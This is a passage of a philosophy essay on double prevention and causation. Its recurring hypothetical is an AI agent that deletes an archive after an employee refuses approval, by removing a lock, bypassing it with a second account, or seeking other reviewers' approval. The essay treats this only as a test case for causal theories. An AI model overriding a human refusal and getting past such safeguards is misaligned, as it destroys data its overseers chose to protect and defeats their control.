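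All this depends on the rule for combining the reviewers' answers. If every reviewer must agree, the answers combine like the gas and the igniter on the grill, where the flame needs both:

*B* = 1 − (*First* × *Second*)

When *First* is 0, the product is 0 and the lock stays on regardless of what the second reviewer says. A second approval therefore doesn't get around the refusal. The agent would have to change the employee's mind or get past the lock in some other way.

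If every reviewer must approve, any one of them can keep the lock on by refusing. For two reviewers with refusals *R1* and *R2*, the equation becomes *B* = 1 − (1 − *R1*) × (1 − *R2*), which is the same as max(*R1*, *R2*). When both refuse, the lock stays on if an agent wins over only one of them. If one approval is enough, the equation is *B* = *R1* × *R2*, and winning over either reviewer opens the lock.

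Two refusals under the stricter rule are like the two assassins' doses of poison, since the lock doesn't depend on either alone. As Hitchcock explains, David Lewis's theory implies that in such cases neither event is a cause, although the two together are. Michael McDermott considers this a flaw in the theory. Jonathan Schaffer's *Overdetermining Causes* (2003) presents a choice between individualism, on which each event is a cause, and collectivism, on which only the pair is. Schaffer counts each event as a cause, and the pair as well.

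Hitchcock doubts that anything is left to disagree about here, as he does with the fielder and the wall. If the agent gets past a lock that either of two refusals was enough to keep on, we can say that it defeated each refusal or that it defeated the two together. Either way, the agent prevented a preventer, because the lock would have protected the archive.

### When one reviewer outranks another

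Reviewers often have unequal authority. Suppose a manager's answer decides, and a deputy's answer counts only if the manager gives none. The table shows whether the lock is on (1) or off (0) under this rule and the two rules for reviewers with equal authority.

| Manager | Deputy | One approval is enough | Everyone must approve | Manager's answer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
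| Approves | Refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Refuses | Approves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rules for equals treat the two middle rows alike, but the rule based on rank does not. Under the rank rule, an agent refused by the manager cannot succeed by going to the deputy, but one refused by the deputy may well succeed by going to the manager, which most organisations would call an appeal.

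The rule also raises a problem about rows in which the reviewers agree. Suppose the employee has refused, and the agent then gets approvals from both the manager and the deputy. Either approval alone would have opened the lock, so it is unclear whether both opened it or only the manager's did.

Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) is about cases of this kind. In one, a major and a sergeant give a soldier the same order at the same moment, and the soldier obeys. Because soldiers follow the higher rank, the soldier seems to have acted on the major's order and not the sergeant's, even though nothing interrupted the sergeant's order. Schaffer also imagines a law of magic under which the first spell of the day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at 6 pm, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Schaffer holds that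 Merlin's spell caused this and Morgana's did not. He presents such cases as a new kind of preemption that the counterfactual theories of the time could not handle.

Philosophers dispute whether trumping is a new variety. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that these cases turn into more familiar ones once we ask when the competition between the causes ends. In her example, a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first lock command of the day receives one command at 6 am and another at noon. If the safe selects the 6 am command immediately, the noon command can't do anything, and this is ordinary preemption. If the safe keeps both commands until midnight and only then checks which came first, both were complete and each would have been enough to lock it. Bernstein considers that a form of overdetermination, like the two doses of poison. She reports that Hitchcock,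 and L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, also regard trumping as overdetermination.

Bernstein doesn't think the two late commands are quite equal, and she calls the case asymmetric overdetermination. The command that loses out is still a cause of sorts, because it reached the moment of decision and would have produced the effect without the other.

She finds it absurd that a law of nature should wait for two processes to finish and then choose between them, but software can reasonably do so. In another of her examples, two students ask for the last place on a course, one at 6 am and one at noon, and at midnight the registrar's computer compares the times and admits the earlier applicant. An approval system could discard the deputy's answer as soon as the manager approves, or it could store both answers until 3 pm and then look up who outranks whom. On Bernstein's account, the deputy's approval is a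 cause of the lock's opening only if the system stores both answers, which an engineer could check.

We can tell the two approvals apart more simply by using the contrasts that mattered for refusals and silence. If either reviewer had stayed silent, the other's approval would still have opened the lock. But if the manager had refused, the lock would have stayed on, whereas if the deputy had refused, it would still have opened. So the lock's opening depends on whether the manager approves rather than refuses, but not on whether the deputy does. That may be enough to work out whose approval let the agent through.

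## Whether preventing a preventer is causing

Suppose the agent's command to delete the archive is waiting in a queue at 2:30 pm. The storage system tries the command once a minute, and the lock rejects it each time. At 2:50 the agent removes the lock, and at 2:51 the command runs and deletes the archive. The system would have tried the command at 2:51 anyway, so the agent's action at 2:50 only removed what would have blocked it. This is a very pure case of disabling, and philosophers disagree about whether removing the lock caused the deletion.

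### The argument from dependence

The argument that it did is short:

1. The archive would have survived if the agent had not taken the lock off.
2. Taking the lock off and the deletion are distinct events.
3. If one event counterfactually depends on another, and the two are distinct, then the other is one of its causes.
4. So taking the lock off is one of the causes of the deletion.

The description of the case guarantees lines 1 and 2, so the dispute is about the general principle in line 3, which Hall calls Dependence and regards as the cornerstone of every counterfactual theory of causation. The principle requires only that dependence be sufficient for causation, not necessary, so cases with backups aren't counterexamples to it. In *Causation as Influence*, David Lewis changes his counterfactual analysis to deal with such cases and still treats double prevention as causation.

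In *Double Prevention and Powers*, Mumford and Anjum (2009) retell an example from Lewis. Billiard balls 1 and 2 collide. If they hadn't, ball 1 would have hit ball 3 and knocked it off course. Instead, ball 3 rolls on and hits ball 4. Lewis concludes that the first collision is a cause of the second, although neither ball 1 nor ball 2 touches ball 3 or ball 4.

Ordinary speech gives the principle some support. As Hall points out, when one event would not have happened without another, we readily say that the first happened partly because of the second. We don't take this back when we learn that the dependence runs through a double prevention. Few people would object to saying that the archive disappeared partly because the agent took the lock off.

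But the principle also implies some odd causal claims. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets the forest on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May and left nothing to burn in June, so the June fire depends on the rain. Bennett finds the conclusion that the rain caused the fire unacceptable. Hall replies that much of the oddity comes from irrelevant thoughts, such as that rain generally puts fires out and that lightning is the cause anyone would mention. The forest's presence in June is surely among the causes of the fire, and the rain is partly responsible for that presence. Hall does come to think that the rain was not a cause in one sense of "cause", but his reasons are general principles rather than how the example sounds.

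### The missing link

One of these principles is locality, according to which a chain of causes, continuous in space and time, connects each cause to its effects. Hall accepts that there could be worlds with action at a distance, but he thinks it would be remarkable for a world to contain any. If Billy's shot caused the bombing, an ordinary air battle involves action at a distance, since nothing travels from the fight to Suzy's plane. The shot would also have to act across a gap in time, and Hall knows of no precedent for that in physics.

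The classical laws for perfectly elastic collisions allow one collision to prevent a second that would have prevented a third. If double prevention is causation, those laws permit action at a distance, and so do nearly all laws except ones under which nothing ever changes. The distinction between laws that permit action at a distance and laws that don't would then be almost trivial, which Hall takes as a sign that something has gone wrong.

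A common reply is that absences fill the gap between the shot and the bombing. Enemy does not elude Billy, does not approach Suzy and does not fire at her. Hall calls the reply desperate because absences have no clear location. If he is at home and therefore not in his office, it is unclear whether his absence from the office is located at home or at the office.

Even if we place each absence where the missing event would have happened, the chain need not reach Suzy. If Enemy had attacked, she might have swerved, and he would then have shot at her in a part of the sky she never actually entered. The absence of his attack would be there, away from Suzy and her bomber. Mumford and Anjum add that a non-event seems to break a causal chain rather than hold it together. They describe two separate processes, one leading up to the collision between balls 1 and 2 and the other to the collision between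 balls 3 and 4.

The objection applies even if the lock and the archive are on the same disc. The agent's action changes the lock, the waiting command changes the archive, and nothing passes from one to the other. A defender of the dependence principle can accept this gap, as Lewis did, but then needs another way to say what is special about action at a distance.

### Facts about the surroundings

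Hall's next objection rests on intrinsicness, the principle that what happens elsewhere can't affect whether one event caused another. More precisely, he considers an event together with all of its causes back to some earlier time. If exact copies of these events occur under the same laws, each copy of a cause must cause the copy of the effect.

The principle is attractive in simple cases. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw would have caused the shattering if Billy had been absent, and it seems his throw can't change that, since his rock never touches the bottle.

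Double prevention doesn't work this way. Suppose there had been a bomb under Enemy's seat, set to explode seconds after Billy fired. Suzy's flight, Billy's shot and the damage to Enemy's plane could all be the same as before. But the bomb would have stopped Enemy anyway, so Suzy's bombing would not have depended on the shot. Whether the shot was a cause would therefore depend on the absence of a bomb that plays no part in the original story.

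The version with Enemy's base is worse for the dependence principle. Billy shoots Enemy down while Enemy is waiting for radio instructions from the base. The bombing depends on Billy's shot if the base would have ordered an attack on the nearest target, but not if it would have ordered Enemy home. In either case, the base learns that he has been shot down and sends nothing. Anyone who wants to keep both principles has to say that the original list of causes was incomplete and add the intentions of the officers at the base. Their intention to order an attack would then be a cause of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

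Locks can have the same structure. Suppose the lock on the archive queries a server in another city to decide whether to reject a command. The deletion depends on the agent's removing the lock if the server would have returned "reject", but not if it would have returned "accept". The agent removes the lock before the lock queries the server, so the server does nothing in either case. To satisfy both principles, we would have to count the server's "reject" setting as a cause of the deletion, even though that setting could only have protected the archive.

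Lewis accepts that causation can depend on the surroundings. Mumford and Anjum report his argument that a theory of causation should cover all possible worlds, including those in which God's will connects each cause to its effect, so that causation there involves more than the cause and the effect. They reply that a concept made for our world need not cover such far-fetched ones. Another defence of his view is that all prevention depends on a threat from elsewhere, so it would be surprising if preventing a preventer were less sensitive to its surroundings.

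Hall argues against giving up locality and intrinsicness because counterfactual theorists need them for cases like the bottle. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Her throw may still count as a cause because an unbroken chain leads from it to the shattering. Another possible explanation is that her throw and its results match what would have happened without Billy, when the shattering would have depended on her throw.

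Lewis tried a different explanation, based on how changes to a cause would change the time and manner of its effect. Hall rejects it with an example from Steve Yablo. This time Billy throws a "Smart Rock" programmed to break the bottle at exactly the moment and in exactly the way that Suzy's rock actually breaks it. Her throw makes no difference even to the details of the shattering, yet it is still the cause. A theorist who wants the right answer here is tempted to use locality or intrinsicness, but double prevention conflicts with both, as well as with transitivity, the principle that a cause of a cause is a cause.

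We can escape Hall's dilemma without either principle by holding fixed, as Halpern and Pearl do, that Billy's rock does not hit the bottle. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw. In *Productive Causation*, an unpublished draft, Abrams objects that this makes causation relative to a choice of what to hold fixed, and perhaps to norms, which seems wrong for a natural relation. This is a real problem, but it is different from the one Hall describes, so his dilemma is more damaging to theories like Lewis's than to the formal definitions.

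### Absences and the Queen's watering can

Mumford and Anjum think that double prevention can be causation only if absences can be causes. Removing the lock brings about the absence of a rejection, which is then supposed to bring about the deletion, so the absence would have to be both an effect and a cause. *The Absent Relata Problem* argues more generally that preventers bring about non-occurrences, so if these are effects at all, some effects are absences.

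If absences can be causes, it is hard to limit how many count. A gardener fails to water some plants and they die, but they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them. Hall notes that the causes of his typing would include a meteorite's failure to hit his house and the President's failure to walk in and interrupt him. The deletion of the archive likewise depended on the absence of a power cut at 2:51 and on nobody unplugging the disc.

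According to Abrams, Sarah McGrath responds to the puzzle about the Queen by holding that the gardener's failure to water the plants was a cause and the Queen's was not, because watering them was the gardener's job. On this view, whether something is a cause depends partly on what ought to have happened. Helen Beebee denies that absences are causes, but she allows them in causal explanations, which on her view only have to give information about an event's causal history. Abrams agrees with Beebee about causation and uses the gardener's duty to explain only why the gardener is responsible.

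McGrath's approach would fit the archive well, since the lock was supposed to be there and a power cut was not. But the problem of too many causes is less serious for disabling than for omissions. Removing the lock was an event at a particular time, and the many things that didn't happen that afternoon don't add to the number of such events. A defender of the dependence principle can also leave absences out of the argument, because lines 1 to 4 refer only to the removal of the lock and the deletion, not to a chain between them.

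Philosophers also disagree about what an absence is and whether it can be a cause. Mumford and Anjum say that an absence is nothing, and so can't have causal powers. Tiehen, in *The Role Functionalist Theory of Absences*, proposes that absences are instances of properties defined by their causal roles. On this view, the absence of the lock might be the system's being in some state or other that lets delete commands through, which is not mysterious. Hall is more deflationary. He takes claims that absences are causes to be claims about what would have happened if a certain sort of event had occurred, and these require no special entities.

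### Causation as physical connection

Dowe argues in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* that nothing involving absences is strictly causation. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. A causal interaction is a crossing of two such paths at which the objects exchange some of that quantity. Someone who throws a rock through a window causes it to break because the rock carries momentum from the hand to the glass, but someone who doesn't throw a rock has no such connection to the window staying intact.

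Dowe uses the term "quasi-causation" for cases without a connection, and defines it in terms of causation that would have happened. On his account, one event prevents another if it interacts with a process that would otherwise have caused the second. An omission quasi-causes an outcome if something else causes the outcome and the omitted event would have prevented it by interfering.

Both definitions apply to the archive case. The agent prevented the 2:51 rejection because it acted on the lock, which would otherwise have caused a rejection. The absence of that rejection quasi-caused the deletion because the waiting command caused the deletion, and a rejection would have stopped the command. The agent's action on the lock and the command's effect on the archive are both genuine causation, but the link between them is only quasi-causation.

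Dowe does not base his case on what seems natural to say. Most people would say that a killer who holds a woman's head under water causes her death, but few would say that a passer-by who throws no rock causes a window to stay whole. On his theory both are quasi-causation, because drowning works by keeping oxygen from the victim. He thinks that people confuse causation with quasi-causation because they often can't tell whether a mechanism involves an absence, and because the difference rarely matters. A quasi-cause can serve as a means to an end, as evidence and as an explanation just as a cause can, and perhaps it can also ground moral responsibility.

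Similarly, the legal philosopher Michael Moore denies that omissions and preventions are causes, though he thinks people can still be to blame for what depends on them.

### Triggers, hearts and muscles

Jonathan Schaffer replies that many of the clearest examples of causation involve double prevention. Pulling the trigger of a gun moves a catch that was holding back a compressed spring, and the spring then drives the firing pin into the cartridge. The finger supplies none of the energy that fires the bullet. If removing a preventer is not causing, then pulling the trigger does not cause the gun to fire.

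Preventers are also removed after the shot and before it. A bullet through the heart kills by stopping the blood flow that would have kept the brain alive. Before the shot, a muscle had to contract for the finger to pull the trigger. A nerve signal releases calcium in the muscle, and the calcium shifts a protein that had been covering the places where the muscle's filaments grip each other. The energy for the contraction is already stored in the muscle. If this is how muscles work, every deliberate bodily movement involves removing a preventer.

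This undermines the contrast between plain causation and double prevention in the bomber story. Billy's shooting down Enemy and Suzy's bombing of the target were supposed to be plain causation, but both involve double prevention, because Billy fires by moving a finger and the bomb falls when a catch releases it.

Dowe can accept all of this, as he already accepts it for drowning. In his view, such facts only show that quasi-causation is very common. But his "quasi-causation" now serves nearly every purpose for which anyone wanted the concept of causation. Abrams quotes Schaffer's complaint that this relation "paddles, waddles, and quacks like causation".

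Mumford and Anjum argue that because we have no firm intuitions about whether double prevention is causation, we should conclude from its strange consequences that it isn't. That may be fair for cases involving billiard balls or distant escorts, but people do have firm views about whether pulling a trigger causes a shot.

The argument from triggers shows only that the everyday word "cause" covers both carrying momentum to a window and removing a catch. One could accept this and still think the two relations differ in an important way.

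### Dependence and production

Hall concludes that there are two kinds of causation. One is dependence, in which absences can take part. The other is production, in which one event helps to generate or bring about another, and locality, intrinsicness and transitivity apply to this kind. Suzy's throw produces the shattering of the bottle even when Billy's rock is close behind, although the shattering does not depend on the throw. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot does not produce it, and the same is true of the June fire and the April rain.

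Hall offers a test for production, though he is much less confident of the test than of the distinction. He looks among the events at some moment before the effect for a set that would have been sufficient for the effect if nothing else had been happening at that moment. The set must include only events needed to make it sufficient. If only one such set exists, its members are, to a first approximation, the producers of the effect.

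At 2:50 pm, the waiting command and the running storage system pass this test, because if nothing else had been happening, no lock would have been in place and the command would have deleted the archive. Removing the lock is not needed in the set, so it is not a producer. If the agent instead bypasses the lock with a command from a second account, that command is needed, since nothing would delete the archive without it, and so it is a producer.

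The first version of the test gives the wrong answer for some locks. Suppose the lock is a check that runs only when a delete command arrives. The command alone is not sufficient for the deletion, because it triggers the check that rejects it, so the smallest sufficient set contains both the command and the agent's disabling of the check. Hall notices the same problem in one of his diagrams and solves it by requiring producers to act through intermediate steps. A moment after the command arrives, the deletion is under way and would finish without anything else. Tracing that process back leads to the command and not to the disabling, so the disabling no longer counts as a producer.

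Hall also finds different uses for the two relations. Production seems to matter for persistence, since an electron's earlier stages must help to produce its later ones. For decisions, dependence matters instead. Suppose you care only about your team winning, and it will certainly win without you but probably lose if you play. You should stay on the bench, even though you could help to produce a win only by playing.

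Explanations use both relations. If someone asks what led up to the deletion, the answer will describe the delete command and how the system carried it out. But citing that command would be a misleading answer to the question of why the archive disappeared even though the employee had refused. The right answer is that the agent removed the lock. Hall thinks that questions about why something happened when something else was set to prevent it call for exactly the events that double prevention picks out. Most people who investigate a circumvented refusal will be asking such a question.

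Hall responds to cases like the gun by saying that what produces what can depend on how closely we look. He imagines a box that fires only when it receives two signals. At that level of description, both signals help to produce the firing. But inside the box, one signal may only block something that would have blocked the other. Similarly, under the approval rule, an approval seems to help produce the deletion until an engineer examines the mechanism and finds that the approval only releases a lock. Hall thinks both descriptions can be right, each in its own context.

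This makes the boundary between disabling and bypassing less sharp than the test suggests. Computers are full of switches, and the signal that operates a transistor lets current through from the power supply instead of providing it. Examined closely, a delete command from a second account may also reach the disc partly by removing obstacles. The command counts as a producer at the level at which people normally describe software, but at the finest level of description there may be little production anywhere in a computer.

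Hall admits that his division of the principles into two groups is a working hypothesis. He has not shown that the principles he assigns to production belong together, and everyday causal talk might be messier than he allows. Hitchcock goes further and doubts that philosophers should be looking for a single causal relation rather than the many ways events can be connected.

### Production without a partner

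Abrams accepts the distinction and denies that dependence is causation. In his example, Suzy turns off the lights as she leaves the office, not knowing that Billy is still there. Charlie comes in and stabs Billy, who can't see him coming. With the lights on, Billy would have escaped. Suzy's action helps explain the stabbing, but Abrams thinks Charlie clearly caused the wound and Suzy did not.

Abrams supports this with several asymmetries between producers and failed preventers. We can trace the route from Charlie to the wound without mentioning Suzy, but her action is relevant only because of his. A process can lead to an outcome by one definite route, while perhaps infinitely many things could have stopped it and didn't. He also argues that the facts about what produced what fix all the facts about dependence, so we don't need a second kind of causation.

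Abrams considers the objection that dependence explains things and guides decisions, and replies that these are features of explanation and decision. Every explanation shows that one thing depends on another, including explanations in logic or morality, where no one would say that the dependence is causal. This seems right about explanation in general, but by his standard, pulling the trigger would explain the shot without causing it. In a note, he says it is questionable whether removing an obstacle counts as production, which is more cautious than denying it.

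Mumford and Anjum reach a similar conclusion from a theory of causal powers. On their view, causation is the passing on of powers. A fire has the power to heat, and by heating someone's body it gives that body the power to heat other things. A power only tends towards its effect, and what happens depends on all the powers at work. They represent powers as arrows that point towards an outcome or away from it, with longer arrows for stronger tendencies. In the simplest cases, the overall tendency is the sum of the arrows.

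They discuss a plant that dies for lack of water. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that dry air pushes the plant towards dehydration with a strength of 3 and regular watering pushes it the other way with a strength of 3, so the plant stays healthy. When the watering stops, only the push towards dehydration remains. On their account, the dry air kills the plant and the missing water does nothing. We mention the water only because it used to be there and would have kept the plant alive. They argue that in double prevention, one power fails to act because another has stopped it, and two failures to cause something don't together make a cause.

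The lock and the waiting command are like the watering and the dry air. While the lock is on, it counteracts the command, and once the lock is off, the command alone deletes the archive. This is a plausible account of what deletes the archive, but the dependence principle was supposed to determine whether there are other causes.

### Who caused the deletion

The table shows what each view implies about two cases. In the first, the agent removes the lock at 2:50 while its command is waiting. In the second, the command comes from a second account and the lock stays on. Both columns assume the agent has no backup route.

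| View | Taking the lock off | Using a second account |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A cause, because the deletion depends on it | A cause |
| Dowe | A quasi-cause | A cause |
| Schaffer | A cause, with no physical connection needed | A cause |
| Hall | A cause by dependence, not by production | A cause in both ways |
| Abrams | Part of the explanation, and doubtful as a cause | A cause |
| Mumford and Anjum | Part of the explanation, not a cause | A cause |

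If another route is in reserve, the command from the second account still produces the deletion. Removing the lock neither produces the deletion nor makes a difference to it, so the removal fits neither of Hall's categories. Hall calls the corresponding case, which has a second escort, unfinished business, and he isn't sure that holding the second escort's inaction fixed will solve it.

Although the views in the table differ in the first column, the agent's waiting command is a cause of the deletion on every one of them. An agent that both removes the lock and sends the command is therefore a cause, whether or not removing the lock counts as one. The disagreement matters more when two agents divide the work. If one agent removes the lock while another's command is waiting in the queue, the first agent is in Billy's position, and on some of these views it caused only the change to the lock,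 not the deletion.

The reason for the command's timing also matters. An agent might send nothing until the storage system confirms that the lock is off. Signals then run from the lock to the agent and from the agent to the archive, as if Billy had radioed Suzy that the way was clear and she had waited for his message before starting her run. Taking the lock off now prompts the command that deletes the archive, as well as removing what would have stopped it. The chain has no gap, so at the ordinary level of description even Dowe could count taking the lock off as a cause.

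## Removing a barrier already in place and stopping one before it acts

The lock had been rejecting the agent's command once a minute before the agent took it off at 2:50 pm, but Billy shot Enemy down before Enemy had done anything to Suzy. Skow thinks this difference decides whether double prevention is causation. He counts an act as a cause of an outcome if it stops something that is already preventing the outcome (interrupting double prevention), but not if it stops something that has not yet begun to prevent it (blocking double prevention).

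### Leaning pillars and a pilot on patrol

Two pillars lean against each other and hold each other up. Someone shoves the first away, and the second falls. The shove prevented the first pillar from preventing the fall, so this is double prevention, and hardly anyone would deny that the shove caused the fall. Skow, who takes the example from L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, counts the case as interrupting because the first pillar was already holding up the second.

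Skow's main example of blocking is another of Hall's stories. Newt, an enemy pilot, is on a routine patrol. Radar has just picked up a bomber, and Newt is about to receive orders to shoot it down, when his plane malfunctions and explodes. The bomber then destroys its target. Skow thinks that, intuitively, the malfunction did not cause the target's destruction. Newt was never preventing the bomber from doing anything. The April rain is also a case of blocking, because the May lightning had not happened when the rain fell. Pulling a trigger, by contrast, counts as interrupting.

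Newt was in the air and would soon have gone after the bomber, so in a broad sense he was already preventing the bombing. In the same sense, someone driving to the grocery store can truthfully say "I'm making an omelette" before cracking any eggs. Skow accepts this use but points to a narrower one, on which the driver is going to make an omelette but hasn't started. Interrupting requires that something is preventing the outcome in the narrow sense, though Skow grants that there will be borderline cases.

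The act also has to end something that is holding back the process leading to the outcome. The malfunction interrupted Newt's flight, but the flight was not holding the bomber back.

These examples support the claim about interrupting better than the claim about blocking. People agree about the pillars and the trigger, but their judgments varied when Hall asked about Billy's shot, which is a case of blocking. If blocking is not causation, we need to explain why a fair number of people thought Billy's shot was a cause.

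### Locality and absences

Skow's other argument starts from three principles that philosophers have used against double prevention: that causation is local, that it is transitive, and that absences cannot be causes or effects. He argues that blocking conflicts with all three principles, while interrupting conflicts with none of them.

Billy can be hundreds of miles from Suzy because Enemy has not reached her yet. A preventer that has not begun to prevent anything can be anywhere. A preventer that is holding something back seems to need contact with it, as the first pillar has with the second. Whoever stops that preventer has to act on it where it is, so the shove leads to the fall without any spatial gap. Skow admits that this reasoning is "too hand-wavy to be a proof" that interrupting is always local.

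The missing proof matters for software, where a barrier can depend on something far away. Suppose a server in another city keeps the archive locked by sending a steady signal, and the agent shuts the server down. This is interrupting, but nothing seems to travel from the server to the archive afterwards. Skow could answer that each stretch of the cable changes in turn from carrying the signal to not carrying it, and that these changes form an unbroken chain. This answer works less well if the server sends one message a minute, because the cable carries nothing between messages and so doesn't change when the next one fails to come.

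That answer relies on Skow's account of absences. He argues that when someone pulls a trigger, the catch stops pushing on the spring, and that this stopping is an event. Only something that has been pushing can stop pushing, whereas anything can fail to push. He also counts a stopping as a positive event because it is a change. On this view, the agent caused the lock to stop rejecting the command, and this change caused the deletion. Newt had not started an attack that could stop, so the malfunction could lead to the bombing only through the absence of an attack.

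A referee for the journal objected that if rain causes the ground to change from dry to wet, it also causes the ground to be wet. In the same way, whatever causes the catch to stop pushing would also cause it not to push, which is an absence. Skow replies that being wet is not an absence, so the example gives no reason to extend the rule to absences. He also doubts that the rain causes the ground to be wet, rather than to become wet, because being wet is a state and he holds that only events can be causes or effects.

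This reply is consistent, but it doesn't remove the suspicion that the absence of a lock is what matters. At 2:51 the command runs because no lock is there, and it would have run the same way if nobody had ever fitted one.

Skow acknowledges that his argument is incomplete. He says little in defence of the three principles, although he thinks that if even one is true, blocking is not causation. He treats the failure of three objections as indirect evidence, not proof, that interrupting is causation, reasoning that if neither blocking nor interrupting were causation, we would expect the objections to work against both.

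His three principles also leave out intrinsicness, which was a problem for Billy's shot when there was a bomb under Enemy's seat. The same problem could arise for interrupting. If a timer would have released the lock just before 2:51 anyway, the deletion doesn't depend on what the agent did at 2:50. We could say that the agent still caused the deletion, just as someone who shoves a pillar seems to cause its partner's fall even if the pillar was about to crumble. But then the causation can't consist in the deletion's dependence on the agent's action.

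### Which workarounds interrupt

Skow does not discuss AI agents, but his distinction between interrupting and blocking applies readily to the archive. Suppose the lock goes on at 2:10 and rejects the agent's command for forty minutes, until the agent disables it at 2:50. The agent has interrupted the lock, so the disabling is a cause of the deletion. An agent that forestalls the lock, so that it never goes on, has blocked it. The forestalling is therefore not a cause of the deletion, though the agent's delete command still is.

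The equations for disabling and forestalling both reduced to *E* = *W*, but only the model for disabling has a variable, *B1*, for the time when the lock was on. Skow makes a related complaint about the diagrams philosophers use to represent double prevention as a network of neurons. Philosophers use the same diagram for both kinds, but its preventing neuron never sends an inhibiting signal, so he concludes that the diagram fits only blocking.

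Skow's thesis is harder to accept when so much depends on a few minutes. Suppose one agent stops the employee's veto from taking effect at 2:09, and another removes the lock at 2:11, after it has rejected a single command. On Skow's thesis, only the second agent's interference is a cause of the deletion. This isn't one of the borderline cases he allows for, because it is clear which lock had started to work. Any distinction between causes and other conditions will separate some similar cases, but most people would probably want a better reason for separating these two than a two-minute difference.

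When the agent bypasses the lock with its second account, it causes the deletion simply by sending the command. This is neither interrupting nor blocking, because the lock never held back commands from that account and still closes its own route. The lock was preventing the deletion until the agent used the second account, but it stopped protecting the archive only because the archive was gone.

This also helps with a check that rejects requests from the agent's own account. Suppose the check has been rejecting a waiting request, and the agent changes the account on that request. The agent has left the check alone and changed what it was holding back, which is like pulling the second pillar away from the first instead of shoving the first one aside. Whoever pulls the second pillar away causes it to fall, whether or not we also call this double prevention.

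### Barriers that were there before the refusal

Under an approval rule, the refusal leaves the lock as it was, so an agent that removes the lock at 2:50 does not interrupt anything the refusal started. At most, the agent interrupts the lock's protection of the archive.

But a lock, like the idle veto, can be on without preventing anything. *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (Woodward, 2006) adopts the psychologist Patricia Cheng's distinction between generative causes and the preventive causes that interfere with them. Gravity pulls on the second pillar the whole time, but a lock on an archive has no generative cause to interfere with until somebody tries to delete the archive.

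On the narrow reading, whether removing the lock counts as interrupting or blocking depends on what the agent was doing beforehand. If its command was already in the queue, the lock was rejecting it, so removing the lock was interrupting. If the agent formed its plan to delete the archive only after removing the lock, the lock had held nothing back, so removing it was blocking, even if the lock had been on for years. An agent that checks the lock every minute, ready to send its command once the lock is off, falls somewhere in between. The lock does keep it from sending the command, but less obviously than a catch holds back a compressed spring.

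Published replies to Skow are hard to find, but an earlier paper, *Absence and Abnormality* (Vaassen 2022), provides a useful test case by comparing two kinds of revolver. With a single-action revolver, the shooter cocks the hammer by hand, and a catch holds it back until the trigger releases it. With a double-action revolver, one pull of the trigger cocks and releases the hammer, and the catch holds it back only if the mechanism malfunctions. Releasing the hammer therefore interrupts the catch in the first revolver and seems to block it in the second.

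Pulling the trigger surely causes the shot in both revolvers. Skow can explain this, because in the double-action revolver the pull also compresses the spring that drives the hammer. But he would apparently have to say that the release itself causes the shot in one revolver and not in the other, which is hard to believe when the mechanisms are so similar. An agent's command has the same structure as the double-action revolver if it both starts a deletion and switches off the check that the deletion would have triggered.

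### Dependence that survives a change of circumstances

Woodward explains differently why some cases of double prevention seem causal and others don't. He claims that people's judgments depend on how easily the dependence could have failed. In an example he takes from David Lewis, a strong letter of recommendation gets someone a job, which leads people to meet and marry who otherwise would not have. Someone is born who would not have existed without the letter, and eventually dies. The death depends on the letter, but even with the letter it would not have happened if, say, a great-grandfather had spent a little less time in a certain bar. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused the death. People readily accept that a shot at point-blank range caused a death, because the shot would have killed the victim in almost any ordinary circumstances.

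Woodward looks at two conditionals: if the cause happens, the effect happens, and if the cause doesn't happen, the effect doesn't. Each may be true as things are but false if circumstances change slightly. He thinks the stability of the first conditional matters more to our judgments than that of the second.

Billy's shot does badly on this measure. If Suzy had changed her mind, or if a second enemy fighter had been nearby, shooting Enemy down would not have led to the bombing. Woodward gives particular weight to changes in what people choose to do. This fits Halpern and Pearl's suggestion that we would be less reluctant to call Billy's shot a cause if Suzy and Enemy were pre-programmed drones. Woodward thinks they are probably right, but calls this an empirical claim.

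Woodward's example of stable double prevention comes from the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes it needs to digest the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. Without lactose, a repressor protein stops the cell from using the genes for these enzymes, a group called the lac operon. Lactose inactivates the repressor, and the cell makes the enzymes. No human choice is involved, and the enzymes' dependence on lactose survives most changes that the bacterium is likely to meet. Natural selection has also favoured the parts together, since one alone would be of no advantage. Genetics textbooks say that lactose "controls" the enzymes, and Woodward finds that we hardly hesitate to call this causation, although no connecting process runs from the lactose to the enzymes.

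Skow also counts the lactose as a cause, because the repressor was already acting on the genes when the lactose inactivated it. The example doesn't favor either account, but a variation might. Suppose a bacterium has always lived in lactose, which inactivates every repressor before it can act on the genes. This is blocking, so on Skow's thesis the lactose does not cause this bacterium to make the enzymes. A geneticist would presumably describe both bacteria the same way.

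Replacing the pilots with drones makes the dependence more stable, but the enemy drone still has not begun to prevent the bombing when Billy shoots it down. If people find this version more causal, then here too their judgments depend on something other than Skow's distinction.

### The backup shover

Skow recognises that his claim is about causation and Woodward's is about judgments. But he assumes that our judgments about such cases are mostly correct, so he needs them to follow his distinction rather than stability. In his counterexample to Woodward, Suzy shoves the first pillar, and the second falls. If the temperature of the room had been very slightly different, someone else would have shoved the first pillar if Suzy had not. So the fall depends on Suzy's shove, but a very slight change in temperature would have removed this dependence. Skow takes Woodward's account to predict that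 people won't judge the shove to be a cause, and he thinks they will.

Woodward's own paper provides a reply. The first conditional, that if Suzy shoves, the pillar falls, is true at any ordinary temperature. The temperature affects only the second, that if she had not shoved, the pillar would not have fallen. Woodward says a causal claim seems unproblematic when the first conditional is stable and the second isn't. He also states his account for simple cases without backup causes. The example therefore seems to refute a cruder theory than his.

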